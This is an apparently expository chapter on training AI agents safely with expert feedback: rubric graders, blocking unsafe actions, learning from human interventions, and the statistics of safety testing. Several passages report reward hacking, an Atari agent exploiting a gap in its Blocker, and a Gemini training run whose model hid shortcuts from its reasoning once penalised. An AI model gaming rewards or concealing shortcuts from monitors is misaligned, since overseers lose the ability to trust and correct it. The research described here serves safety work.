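Developers of language-model agents mostly have experts write their standard down as a list of criteria, called a rubric. During training, a second language model checks the agent's work against the rubric. This second model acts as a learned reviewer, but it gets the experts' knowledge as text instead of inferring it from thousands of verdicts. The method suits experts who can explain their standard in words but can't turn it into a formula.

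During training, the agent usually attempts the same task several times, the grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm called GRPO shifts the agent towards the attempts that scored above the group's average. In the simplest version, the score is the share of criteria met, so an attempt that meets 28 of 30 criteria scores higher than one that meets 15.

A grader may misread criteria that seem clear to an expert. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts at Surge AI, a training data company, check for this. The expert marks a sample answer by hand and compares her verdict with the grader's. If they differ because the wording is ambiguous, she rewrites the criterion. Then she edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and makes sure that the grader's verdict changes too. For example, one criterion asked for a poem without alliteration,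 and the grader counted the words "his heart" as a violation. The expert then defined alliteration as the repetition of stressed initial consonants. Mehta and colleagues consider this check especially important in training, because reinforcement learning readily exploits a grader's mistakes.

Experts' criteria can improve an agent's work. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta et al., 2026) reports that the pass rate of GLM 4.6, a large open model, rose by 11.4 percentage points on held-out tasks after training on 1,000 tasks in a simulated business, with 16 attempts per task. But these criteria measured whether the agent did its job, not whether it did so safely. The grader also marked the agent's final response, so it could easily miss an unsafe action along the way.

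### Physicians' criteria for health advice

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show more clearly in *ClinAlign* what the experts contribute, although they trained a model that answers health questions, not an agent that uses tools. They collected 7,034 real medical questions with two answers each. For each question, three physicians chose the better answer, and GPT-5.1 drafted criteria to explain the majority's choice. One physician then corrected the draft and another checked the corrections, for up to three rounds. The work took 111 physicians a total of 632 hours.

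The team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, using eight answers per question and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as the grader. One version learned from GPT-5.1's unedited drafts and another from the physicians' revisions. Physicians also helped the team condense the criteria into 119 general principles, such as how to advise someone who may be having an emergency. GPT-5.1 used these principles to write criteria for the original questions and 16,872 more, without a physician checking each one.

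| Training criteria | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, all questions | Safety and ethics (LLMEval-Med) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Physicians' revisions | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Principles, with extra questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

HealthBench and LLMEval-Med are tests of medical language models. Most of the improvement on the hard questions came from the drafts, before physicians corrected them. The physicians' revisions added 1.7 points on those questions and 4.1 points on HealthBench as a whole, but the safety score was 3.6 points lower than with the drafts. Lyu and colleagues write that the revisions made safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but this score doesn't support that claim. The difference may be due to chance, but it is no evidence that expert editing made the model safer. The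 physicians seem to have helped more through the principles, which allowed their judgement to be applied to questions they never saw.

The grader also introduces errors. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.6 per cent of 11,446 judgements. If GPT-4.1 was always right, an answer graded on 15 criteria would have about two wrong marks. GPT-4.1 is also a language model, so the comparison doesn't show how often a physician would disagree with Qwen3-32B.

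### Serious violations and false passes

A single safety error can outweigh a lot of good work in the NATS instructors' grades, but not in an average over criteria. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026), a simulated emergency department for testing AI agents, sets the reward to 0 if the agent breaches any criterion marked as safety-critical, and otherwise to the share of criteria met. An agent that meets 10 of 11 criteria but gives a blood thinner to a patient with a suspected tear in the aorta gets 0, whereas a plain average would give it 0.91.

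This strictness can make learning difficult. On HealthCraft's multi-step tasks, two leading models from early 2026 nearly always breached at least one safety-critical criterion. If every attempt at a task scores 0, no attempt is better than the group's average, so GRPO has no signal to learn from.

Dent, a physician, released HealthCraft for evaluation only and warns that its reward is not yet safe to train on. One reason is that an agent meets many of the safety criteria by refraining from something. In a pilot of 60 runs on tasks that call for restraint, agents met 92.9 per cent of such criteria. An agent in training could therefore earn most of these points by doing very little.

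The grader is another reason. For 44 criteria that a language model had been grading, Dent used a program to check the log of the agent's actions. The program and the grader disagreed 63 times, and in 73 per cent of these cases the grader had passed the agent based on actions that were not in the log. Such errors make the score too high in an evaluation, and in training they would reward the agent for work it hadn't done.

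A program can replace the grader wherever the log contains enough information to check a criterion. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained tool-using agents this way. Its criteria cover whether the agent called the right tools, passed them safe inputs, gave the user a safe response and was helpful. A language model judged only whether the agent had refused a request. After training on 2,353 cases, Qwen3-8B's average risk score on four safety tests fell from 52.7 to 15.9 per cent, while its score for using tools correctly fell only from 83.7 to 79.5. A simpler reward, based on whether the agent refused harmful requests and used permitted tools, reduced the risk score to 24.2, so the detailed criteria seem to have helped.

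However, GPT-5.1 generated those criteria and the tasks, and no experts helped write the criteria. Loye and colleagues show that detailed safety criteria can change an agent's behavior, and Lyu and colleagues show that a model can learn from criteria that experts have revised. Neither study trained an agent on safety criteria written by people who work under the relevant standard.

A grader in a real organisation would also have to identify which standard applies. Deleting a file may be fine in a personal folder but need approval on a shared server. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to select the relevant rules from a library before it judges an agent's trajectory. The model's average score for detecting unsafe behaviour on six tests was 88.2 out of 100, compared with 85.8 for a version trained without rule selection. The rules and training examples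 were synthetic, and Jiang and colleagues haven't used the model's verdicts to train an agent.

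## Blocking and replacing unsafe actions during training

RLSF, TraCeS and the language-model graders all judge an action after the agent has taken it. That does no harm in a simulator, but a delivery robot learning on real pavements would have to hit someone before a reviewer could label the collision unsafe. The reviewer therefore has to judge each of the robot's actions before the robot carries it out.

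In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a human reviews each action the agent proposes during training and either allows it or replaces it with a safe one. When the human blocks an action, the agent receives a penalty instead of the reward for that step.

Training can take many millions of steps, too many for a person to watch. A program therefore records each situation, the proposed action, and whether the human blocked it. A model that Saunders and colleagues call the Blocker learns from these records to review actions. Once the Blocker performs well on records it was not trained on, it permanently replaces the human.

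### The Atari experiment of 2017

The team tried the scheme on three Atari games. Nothing in these games is really dangerous, so they declared certain outcomes catastrophic.

| Game | Declared catastrophe | What happened to a blocked action | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | The Blocker moved the paddle up instead | No catastrophes |
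| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own defensive barriers | The Blocker kept the move but removed the shot | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The bird dies on the first level | The agent had to choose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Two members of the team slowed the games down and watched every frame for the first 4.5 hours. They then trained the Blocker, a neural network that takes the screen image and the proposed action as input, and let the agent continue at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker stopped any action whose estimated danger was above a threshold. To avoid missing a catastrophe, a developer can start with a very low threshold, which also blocks many harmless actions, and raise it until the agent can learn the game.

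Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. In Pong and Space Invaders, blocking prevented all catastrophes, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, blocking did not prevent every death, but it reduced the rate from one death in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

The Pong Blocker also worked on agents that were not used to train it. One of these had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, and the Blocker stopped it every time. Developers could therefore test new agents without repeating the human's work, at least when the danger is as easy to recognise as a strip at the bottom of a screen.

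The right examples can be hard to collect, as happened in Space Invaders. After the human blocked the agent from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went near the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that they would have needed about 70 hours of labelling to see enough shots at all three. To avoid this, they started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right.

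### Why penalties alone never reached zero

For comparison, the team trained agents whose catastrophic actions a human blocked only at first. Afterwards, the agents could carry out these actions but were still penalized for them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could earn in a game, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they kept causing them in all three games.

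In Pong the reason was that the agent forgot what it had learned. An agent that has learned to avoid the forbidden zone no longer visits it, so its new training data contain no examples of the penalty. Updates to the neural network that are meant to improve play elsewhere can also change what the agent does near the zone. After one agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. It eventually entered the zone, received the penalty and had to learn to avoid the zone again.

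Saunders and colleagues checked this explanation by switching off learning in a trained agent and counting how often it attempted a catastrophe. Attempts fell from 0.012 per game to 0.003. They fell to zero when the agent, with learning still off, always took its highest-rated action instead of choosing partly at random. When the randomness was removed but learning continued, attempts rose to 0.079 per game.

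This agent had trained behind the Blocker, which would have caught its attempts at forbidden moves. But a developer who removed the Blocker at the end of training and let the agent keep learning would release an agent that still tries a forbidden move about once in a hundred games. Reviewers should therefore assess the agent and its Blocker as one system.

The test covered only Pong. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm reduced every reward to +1 or −1, so no penalty could outweigh the rewards from the rest of the game. The agent may have kept shooting its barriers because it lost little reward by doing so.

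### The agent finds a gap in the Blocker

Road Runner was harder partly because its reward encourages dying. The second level takes a long time to master, so the agent can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level. It can therefore gain points from any death that the Blocker fails to recognise.

The first Blocker worked well for about 16 million frames. Then the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the bird running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote to kill it. Birds in that position look different from birds elsewhere, which is presumably why the Blocker missed them. The agent found this gap through random exploration, and the reward then reinforced the behavior.

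Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker, then retrained it. The average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This result suggests that developers should check their reviewers' existing labels before asking for more. The new Blocker may still have gaps, and the agent will keep searching for them as long as dying increases its reward. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human back for further rounds of labelling as the agent's behaviour changes.

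A program can enforce a correction without a classifier if people can state the correction in words. In the lecture *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback*, Pek (2022) describes a simulated coffee-delivery robot that got stuck on carpets. A person with no special training suggested that it never drive onto them. The developers turned this suggestion into a "shield", a filter that removes forbidden actions, and retrained the robot with it. The robot then delivered the coffee, which it never did when retrained without the shield. Pek warns that a wrong suggestion may produce a solution that fails elsewhere.

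### One correction, three training signals

The Blocker learns which actions the human stopped. Her intervention also shows when she lost confidence in the agent and what she did instead, and other researchers use this information to train the agent itself. There are three main approaches:

- Copy what the human did. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, let a driver take the wheel and train the agent to imitate her.
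- Treat the intervention as bad news. In *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the agent receives a negative reward for the step that made the human step in.
- Add her actions to the agent's experience. HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) present in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, gives her corrections extra weight in ordinary reinforcement learning.

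Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 15 metres a second towards a parked van, with a safety driver on board. The agent makes one decision a second. It chooses not to slow down when the van is 48 metres away, and again when it is 33 metres away. The driver brakes as hard as she can at 18 metres, and the car stops two seconds later, 3 metres from the van. The figures are invented, but Luo and colleagues use a similar emergency stop to motivate RLIF.

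| Distance to the van | Action | HG-DAgger | RLIF | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 m | Agent keeps its speed | Not used | Reward 0 | Stored as ordinary experience |
| 33 m | Agent keeps its speed | Not used | Reward −1 | Stored as ordinary experience |
| 18 m | Driver brakes hard | Example to copy | Reward 0 | Stored as experience and as a demonstration |
| 7 m | Driver brakes hard | Example to copy | Reward 0 | Stored as experience and as a demonstration |

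### Imitating the driver

HG-DAgger is a variant of DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They designed DAgger to solve a problem with training an agent on recordings of a good driver. The agent sees only the situations that good drivers get into, so its first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, where it is more likely to make another.

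If the agent errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert would reach, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as T²ε. With one error in 1,000 steps and a run of 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes. DAgger lets the agent act, asks the expert what she would have done in every situation it reached, adds her answers to the data and retrains the agent. The expected number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to T, as long as the expert could recover quickly from the agent's mistakes.

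Ross and colleagues tried this in a racing game whose track floats in space. Training the kart to copy more of a human's laps didn't stop it from falling off. With DAgger, which added one lap of corrections per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

Drivers find it hard to say how they would steer a car that doesn't respond to them, and Kelly and colleagues feared that the drivers' answers would be poor. In HG-DAgger, the driver therefore takes full control when she sees danger and keeps it until the car is safe. Only her actions during the recovery become training data.

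In the example, the agent gets two lessons, both essentially to brake hard when close to a van. It learns to make an emergency stop but not to slow down at 48 metres, because the driver wasn't in control at that point. Under the original DAgger, she would also have said what to do at that moment.

### Learning from the moment of intervention

RLIF ignores the quality of the driver's braking and trains the agent to avoid whatever makes her intervene. Keeping speed at 33 metres gets a value of −1. What happens to the step before depends on whether the agent could still have saved the situation. With a discount factor of 0.99,

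$$Q(48\text{ m, keep speed}) = 0 + 0.99 \times \max_a Q(33\text{ m}, a)$$

If slowing down at 33 metres would have reassured the driver, the best action there has a value of 0, and keeping speed at 48 metres also has a value of 0. If she would have taken over whatever the car did at 33 metres, the best action there has a value of −1. Keeping speed at 48 metres then has a value of −0.99, and the agent learns to slow down earlier than the driver showed it.

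This makes RLIF suitable for reviewers who can recognise a bad decision but can't make a better one. In one test with a simulated two-legged robot, the expert's own walking scored about 20 on a scale where a good expert scores 100. Luo and colleagues report that RLIF scored 103 and HG-DAgger scored 12. However, the simulated expert used a separate and much better judge of the robot's actions to decide when to step in. When it stepped in at random moments, RLIF scored only 19.

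With a real person intervening, a robot arm learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole, with a 100 per cent success rate. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95 per cent success rate.

The −1 has two weaknesses as a safety signal. First, it is the same for a near-collision with a child as for a clumsy lane change. Second, RLIF uses no other reward, so if the driver steps in only when there is danger, a car that stays parked gets a perfect score. The developers would have to combine the interventions with an ordinary reward for reaching the destination.

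### Adding corrections to the agent's experience

HIL-SERL keeps one store of everything that happened and another of the human's demonstrations and corrections. Each training batch takes half its steps from each store, so the driver's two seconds of braking make up a larger share of the training data than of the trip. The agent uses those seconds to estimate Q-values, based on a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, and doesn't have to copy the braking.

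Suppose the trip continues after the stop and ends well, and the agent values the stopped car's situation at 0.60. Braking at 18 metres is then worth 0.60 × 0.99², or 0.588. Once the agent has learned to brake there, keeping speed at 33 metres is worth 0.99 times that, or 0.582. The agent therefore rates the approach that frightened the driver almost as highly as the braking that corrected it. It may well learn a better option than an emergency stop, such as changing lanes early, because that gets it to the destination sooner. But nothing in the reward makes it leave a safe gap when it passes the van.

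HIL-SERL therefore treats corrections as help with the task, not as judgments about safety. This worked very well when Luo and colleagues tested it on robot arms, probably because a careless movement in their tasks usually spoils the task too. The tasks included fitting memory cards into a computer and assembling a car dashboard. After training, which took one to two and a half hours for most tasks, the robots succeeded in every test. Policies trained by imitation, in most cases HG-DAgger with a similar amount of human help, had an average success rate of 49.7 per cent.

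The corrections were essential for some of these tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robots inserted the memory card in 48 per cent of attempts and never assembled the dashboard. The share of steps under human control fell to zero during training. Luo and colleagues advise operators to keep corrections short, because long interventions that end in success make the agent overestimate its chances.

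### A car that learned on a campus

*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the first two signals in a driving system called H-DSAC. When the human driver overrides the agent, the driver's action gets a value of +1 and the agent's rejected action gets −1. The learning algorithm, which uses no other reward, then spreads these values to earlier steps.

They first tested the system in a driving simulator, where each collision adds 1 to the safety cost.

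| | Training steps | Steps driven by a human | Safety cost in training | Crashes per test trip | Test trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of learner, no human | 1,000,000 | None | About 7,440 | 0.47 | 77% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 34,900 | 56 | 2.1 | 30% |
| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 14,800 | 32 | 0.31 | 83% |
| Human driver | – | 50,000 | 23 | 0.39 | 97% |

Training was far safer with a human present. This was partly because training was much shorter, but the safety cost per thousand steps was also lower, at 0.64 compared with 7.4 for the learner without a human. The human driving alone had a similar rate of 0.46.

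The finished agent was less impressive in tests, where it drove without supervision and crashed about once in three trips. Its crash rate was slightly lower than the human's, but it completed fewer trips, and a car that doesn't get far has fewer chances to crash. An agent trained only to copy recorded driving had just 0.12 crashes per trip but never reached its destination.

Li and colleagues then trained a real vehicle on the roads of Tianjin University for 100,000 steps, about two hours by their estimate. The driver took over often during the first 10,000 steps and progressively less until about 40,000. At around 50,000 steps the car met more pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and the takeover rate jumped. By 80,000 steps it completed the route without help. A falling takeover rate shows only that the agent can handle what it has met so far, so a developer who had stopped at 40,000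 steps would have overestimated the car. For the real vehicle, Li and colleagues describe successful manoeuvres, including on a second route, but give no counts of crashes or near misses.

### Automating the timing

Watching a robot throughout its training tires the operator, so several groups have tried to automate the decision to step in. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains the agent to predict when a human would take over and to ask for help at those moments. In simulated driving, this approach needed fewer interventions than earlier methods, but no real people took part.

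Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, found that operators intervene in HIL-SERL in three main situations: when the arm moves back and forth around one spot, keeps moving away from its target, or is about to hit an obstacle. Only the last is clearly about safety. Their system, AutoSERL, steers the arm back when it strays more than 2 centimetres from the path recorded in one successful attempt. This also protects the arm from collisions, because the person who recorded the path kept clear of obstacles.

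Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, train a second agent to decide when to intervene. This agent regularly chooses which of three controllers should move the robot: the policy in training, a program that returns the arm to a recorded path, or a program with a plan for the task. It receives the task reward, minus a penalty for using either program. The system periodically runs the policy without help to measure how good it has become.

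The team compared the systems on five tasks with a real robot arm, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel.

| | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

Over 300 attempts each, UniIntervene++ succeeded about 18 more times than HIL-SERL. The fall in human control is much more striking, but the robot still received help in 56.04 per cent of training steps, nearly all of it from the two programs. Somebody also has to provide a plan for each task, and without the program that uses it, the success rate fell to zero on both tasks where the team tested this.

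The second agent also steps in when it expects help to improve the result, so its interventions don't necessarily indicate danger. Lin and colleagues kept a human override for safety, which means an operator still has to watch. People used the override mainly early in training, when the policy got into unsafe states. Lin and colleagues don't report how many collisions or other safety incidents there were, so the 0.77 per cent shows how much work the operator was spared, but not how safe the training was.

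### Slow environments and last-moment rescues

Live blocking works only if the reviewer has time to act. Kelly and colleagues say that HG-DAgger is unsuitable wherever the expert can't quickly recognise danger and react to it. Luo and colleagues gave up on live corrections for one task, in which a robot whips a block out of a Jenga tower, and recorded 30 demonstrations instead. Developers can slow down or pause an agent that works on a computer, for example before it deletes a file. But Saunders and colleagues say this may make training too slow. They calculated that even some other Atari games would need an impractical amount of human time.

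The harm must also be avoidable at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that meet this requirement. In Pong, for example, the paddle can still move up just before it enters the forbidden zone. Losing a point is different, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. A doctor has plenty of time to review a sepsis agent's recommendation every four hours, but excess fluid builds up over many doses, so changing any one dose may not prevent the harm.

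Blocking an unsafe action at the last moment requires little expertise. The people who watched the Atari agents only had to see a catastrophe coming and know one move that would avert it; they didn't have to be good at the games. Expert reviewers are more valuable when the danger is further away. An air traffic controller who blocks BAW123's direct climb has to act when the agent proposes the clearance, while the two aircraft are still far apart and nothing on the screen looks wrong.

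## Checking whether the retrained agent is safer

Retraining the agent with penalties, learned costs or blocked actions produces a new policy that nobody has reviewed. The developers meant to change the decisions the reviewers objected to, but they have probably changed others as well.

### How a correction spreads

One neural network chooses all the delivery robot's actions, so training it to act differently near people can also change how it acts elsewhere. Suppose the old robot passed within half a metre of a person on 20 of every 1,000 trips. The developers add a penalty for doing this, and the retrained robot does it on only 2. But it now makes room by driving along the outer edge of the pavement, and on 25 trips it drops a wheel into the road. The robot therefore has more unsafe trips than before, even though the fault the inspectors reported has almost gone.

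The inspectors' earlier verdicts can't show whether the retrained robot is safer, because the old robot kept close to the shopfronts and they never saw it at the edge of the pavement. A learned reviewer trained on those verdicts would have no examples from there, and could fail as the Blocker did when the Road Runner bird moved to an unfamiliar corner of the screen.

Chance also affects the result, because training an agent twice with the same method can produce quite different policies. In one TraCeS test, for example, the cost varied widely between training runs. Developers therefore can't assume that a test result for one network holds for another trained the same way.

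### Old failures, held-out cases and fresh cases

The obvious first step is to rerun every case that the old agent failed, which software engineers call regression testing. If the new robot still squeezes past the pram, the correction didn't work and the developers can stop testing. If it passes, that shows little more than that the agent now handles cases it may have trained on.

A retrained agent can also pass by luck. Suppose the old robot squeezes past a pram on half its attempts at a certain kind of corner, and the developers collect 40 scenes in which it did so. If they reran those scenes without retraining the robot, it would behave well in about 20 of them. They should therefore rerun the old policy alongside the new one, or they may credit the retraining with improvements that would have appeared anyway.

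Comparing the original and retrained agents is fairer on held-out cases, which neither the agents nor their developers have seen. Both agents start from the same situations, and a simulator computes what happens after each action, which a recording can't do.

Once developers have read why their agent failed a held-out case and have fixed the fault, that case is no longer held out and belongs with the old failures. Hawk's second assessment has this problem because it appears to have used the same three exercises as the first. Assessors can replace the cases after each round. They can instead tell the developers only the grade, but then the developers lose the comments that help them most.

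Held-out cases chosen before the retraining may also contain no robots at the edge of the pavement. The reviewers need fresh cases to see the situations that the new policy itself gets into, so the developers run it in varied conditions and draw trajectories at random from the results. The random draw lets the reviewers estimate how often the agent fails. A selection of alarming clips may uncover more faults, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

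### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose reviewers find nothing wrong in n independent cases. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost −3. With 300 clean cases, the developers can say the failure rate is under 1 per cent. That may not be good enough, because a fleet of robots making 200 deliveries a day could still have nearly two unsafe trips daily. To claim a failure rate below one in 10,000, the developers would need 30,000 clean cases.

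A test that allows no failures also tends to reject good agents. For tests that allow a few failures, the table gives the number of cases needed to support a claim of "under 1 per cent" and the chance that an agent with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent would pass.

| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance that the 0.5% agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
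| 3 | 773 | 46% |

An agent that is twice as safe as required still fails the shortest test almost four times in five. Its developers will be tempted to retrain it slightly and try again, but each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If they test ten versions on 300 new cases each, and every version has a true failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one passes without a failure is about 40 per cent. They should fix the number of attempts beforehand or use a larger test for each new one.

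The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Three hundred clips from 30 trips may amount to little more than 30 independent cases, because a robot that behaves well at the start of a street will probably behave well further along. In the worst case, the clean result supports only the claim that the failure rate is under 10 per cent.

It also assumes that the reviewers notice every failure. The intensive care physicians stopped 83 per cent of dangerous doses, and reviewers with that detection rate could claim only that the failure rate is under 1.2 per cent after 300 clean verdicts. The people who checked Magentic-UI caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, and at that detection rate the limit would be about 1.8 per cent.

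Showing that a new version is safer than the old one takes far more cases. If the old version fails at a rate of p₁ and the new one at p₂, the number of cases for each version is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here 1.96 sets a 5 per cent limit on the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, or a four in five chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a fall from 2 to 1 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 cases per version. A team that reviewed 300 cases of each version would probably miss this fall, even though halving the number of unsafe decisions would be a very good result for a round of retraining.

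Testing both versions on the same held-out cases reduces the number of cases needed, because only those on which the versions differ matter. If the new version corrects failures in 1.2 per cent of cases and introduces failures in another 0.2 per cent, about 1,100 shared cases are enough. But human reviewers still cannot check enough cases to detect small improvements. Unsafe decisions by the AI Clinician fell from 2.04 to 1.92 per cent after retraining, and detecting a change of that size in separate samples would take more than 200,000 independent cases per version. Festor and colleagues could measure the change only because a program checked the decisions.

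### When the agent learns to look safe

An agent trained on reviewers' verdicts learns whatever earns good verdicts, and reviewers can judge only what they see. If the pavement inspectors see only footage from the robot's front camera, their verdicts won't teach it to be careful around people behind it. The robot might even learn to turn away just before it brushes against somebody, so that the contact happens out of view. The inspectors would then give it better verdicts even though its behaviour had stayed the same or got worse.

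Language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, which provides much of the evidence about them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) includes Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered this reasoning too. A shortcut, or reward hack, earns a high score without doing the task properly, for example with code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

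Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, open mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61 per cent, but features of its solutions that usually accompany shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

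A reviewer who relied on the model's reasoning would have wrongly seen a slight improvement. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of the run, and 89 of them appeared in its reasoning. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, there would be 126 at the end, and 80 would appear in the reasoning. The reviewer would see 9 fewer shortcuts, although the number missing from the reasoning had risen from 11 to 46.

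In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was very likely the cause. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages could be quite different elsewhere. The direction of the effect is unsurprising, though, because a model can escape a penalty on its written reasoning by not mentioning the shortcut, which is easier than giving it up.

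Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and developers of other agents could adopt a similar rule. They should train on evidence that the agent can't easily improve without behaving better, such as the measured distance between a robot and a pedestrian, or the files that a task changed. The agent's reasoning and its report to the user are better kept for checking. Developers should also keep some of the harder-to-fake evidence out of training. If images from a rear camera never enter the cost function, reviewers can use them to check whether the robot has become careful or has only learned what the front camera records.

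When a reviewer finds a shortcut in the agent's reasoning, the developers have to correct a real fault without penalising the sentence that revealed it, which makes the correction harder. They could, for instance, write a stricter test for the code. They also have to be careful how they choose between versions. If they train ten and release the one with the cleanest reasoning, they may well pick the one that hides the most, even though they never penalised the reasoning.

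Comparing two runs, as Google did, is one way to find out which part of training caused a change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) proposes a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help developers remove the cause of an unwanted trait instead of penalising its visible signs.

### Whether people notice a harmful update

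Developers will often want to show reviewers what their feedback has achieved. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested whether people can tell from such a demonstration if an agent has improved.

The agent moved around a small grid collecting coloured balls. A blue ball was worth 4 points, a green one 2 and a red one −2, and the agent lost 3 points for entering lava and 0.1 for every step. In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent and corrected the actions she disagreed with. A program then looked through a small bank of policies trained in advance and proposed the one that best matched all her corrections so far. The 280 participants whose data the team analysed fell into four groups:

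- One group saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected.
- Another saw them on a board chosen at random.
- A third saw them on the board where their scores differed most.
- The control group saw only a notice that the agent had changed, and got the new policy automatically.

Everyone except the control group could accept the update or keep the old policy.

In the control group, 65 per cent of updates raised the agent's average score over 18 test boards, so a person who accepted every update would have been right about two times in three. When an update made the agent worse, participants who saw the board they had corrected chose the better policy only 42.0 per cent of the time, which is below chance, even though the researchers had warned them that this could happen. Participants who saw the board with the greatest difference chose correctly 72.7 per cent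 of the time.

The replay of the corrected board did help participants recognise when an update had improved play on that board. In those cases, 89.8 per cent of this group's judgements were correct, compared with 77.7 per cent in the group that saw the greatest difference. Participants also rated the replay higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55). A pavement inspector who watches the robot give way to the pram she complained about may likewise be satisfied but misjudge the robot as a whole.

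Solomon and colleagues point out that their participants were not experts and that a grid with ready-made policies is much simpler than real work. Their program also found the board with the greatest difference by scoring both policies with the true reward, which developers lack when they need expert reviewers. Developers would have to use a substitute, such as scenes where the two versions choose different actions, and many of those differences will have nothing to do with safety. Even with the best display, participants accepted more than a quarter of the harmful updates. Side-by-side clips are a good way to discover what has changed, but the decision to release an agent should be based on counted failures.

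### Updates under a regulator's plan

Reviewing every retrained version from the beginning would delay useful corrections, but if a regulator reviewed only the first version, its approval would soon apply to something nobody uses any more. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers deal with this by including a predetermined change control plan in their application to sell the device. The plan describes future changes, and the FDA reviews it together with the device.

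The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), the agency issued it on 18 August 2025, after a first version in December 2024. In it, the FDA recommends a plan in three parts. The example in the table is invented.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example for a sepsis agent |
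|---|---|---|
| Description of the changes | What the manufacturer intends to modify | Retraining twice a year on new records from adult intensive care, with the same drugs and dose levels |
| Protocol | How it will develop, test and introduce each change | Old failures, 3,000 new held-out cases and a limit on unsafe recommendations |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and how to reduce the risks | The risk that a correction for low blood pressure leads to too much vasopressor |

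Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new submission each time. The manufacturer must follow the plan exactly, and any departure from it or change outside it needs a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The sepsis agent's manufacturer could therefore release the next retrained version if that version passed the tests, but would have to make a new submission to the FDA before offering the agent to emergency departments or letting it give drugs automatically.

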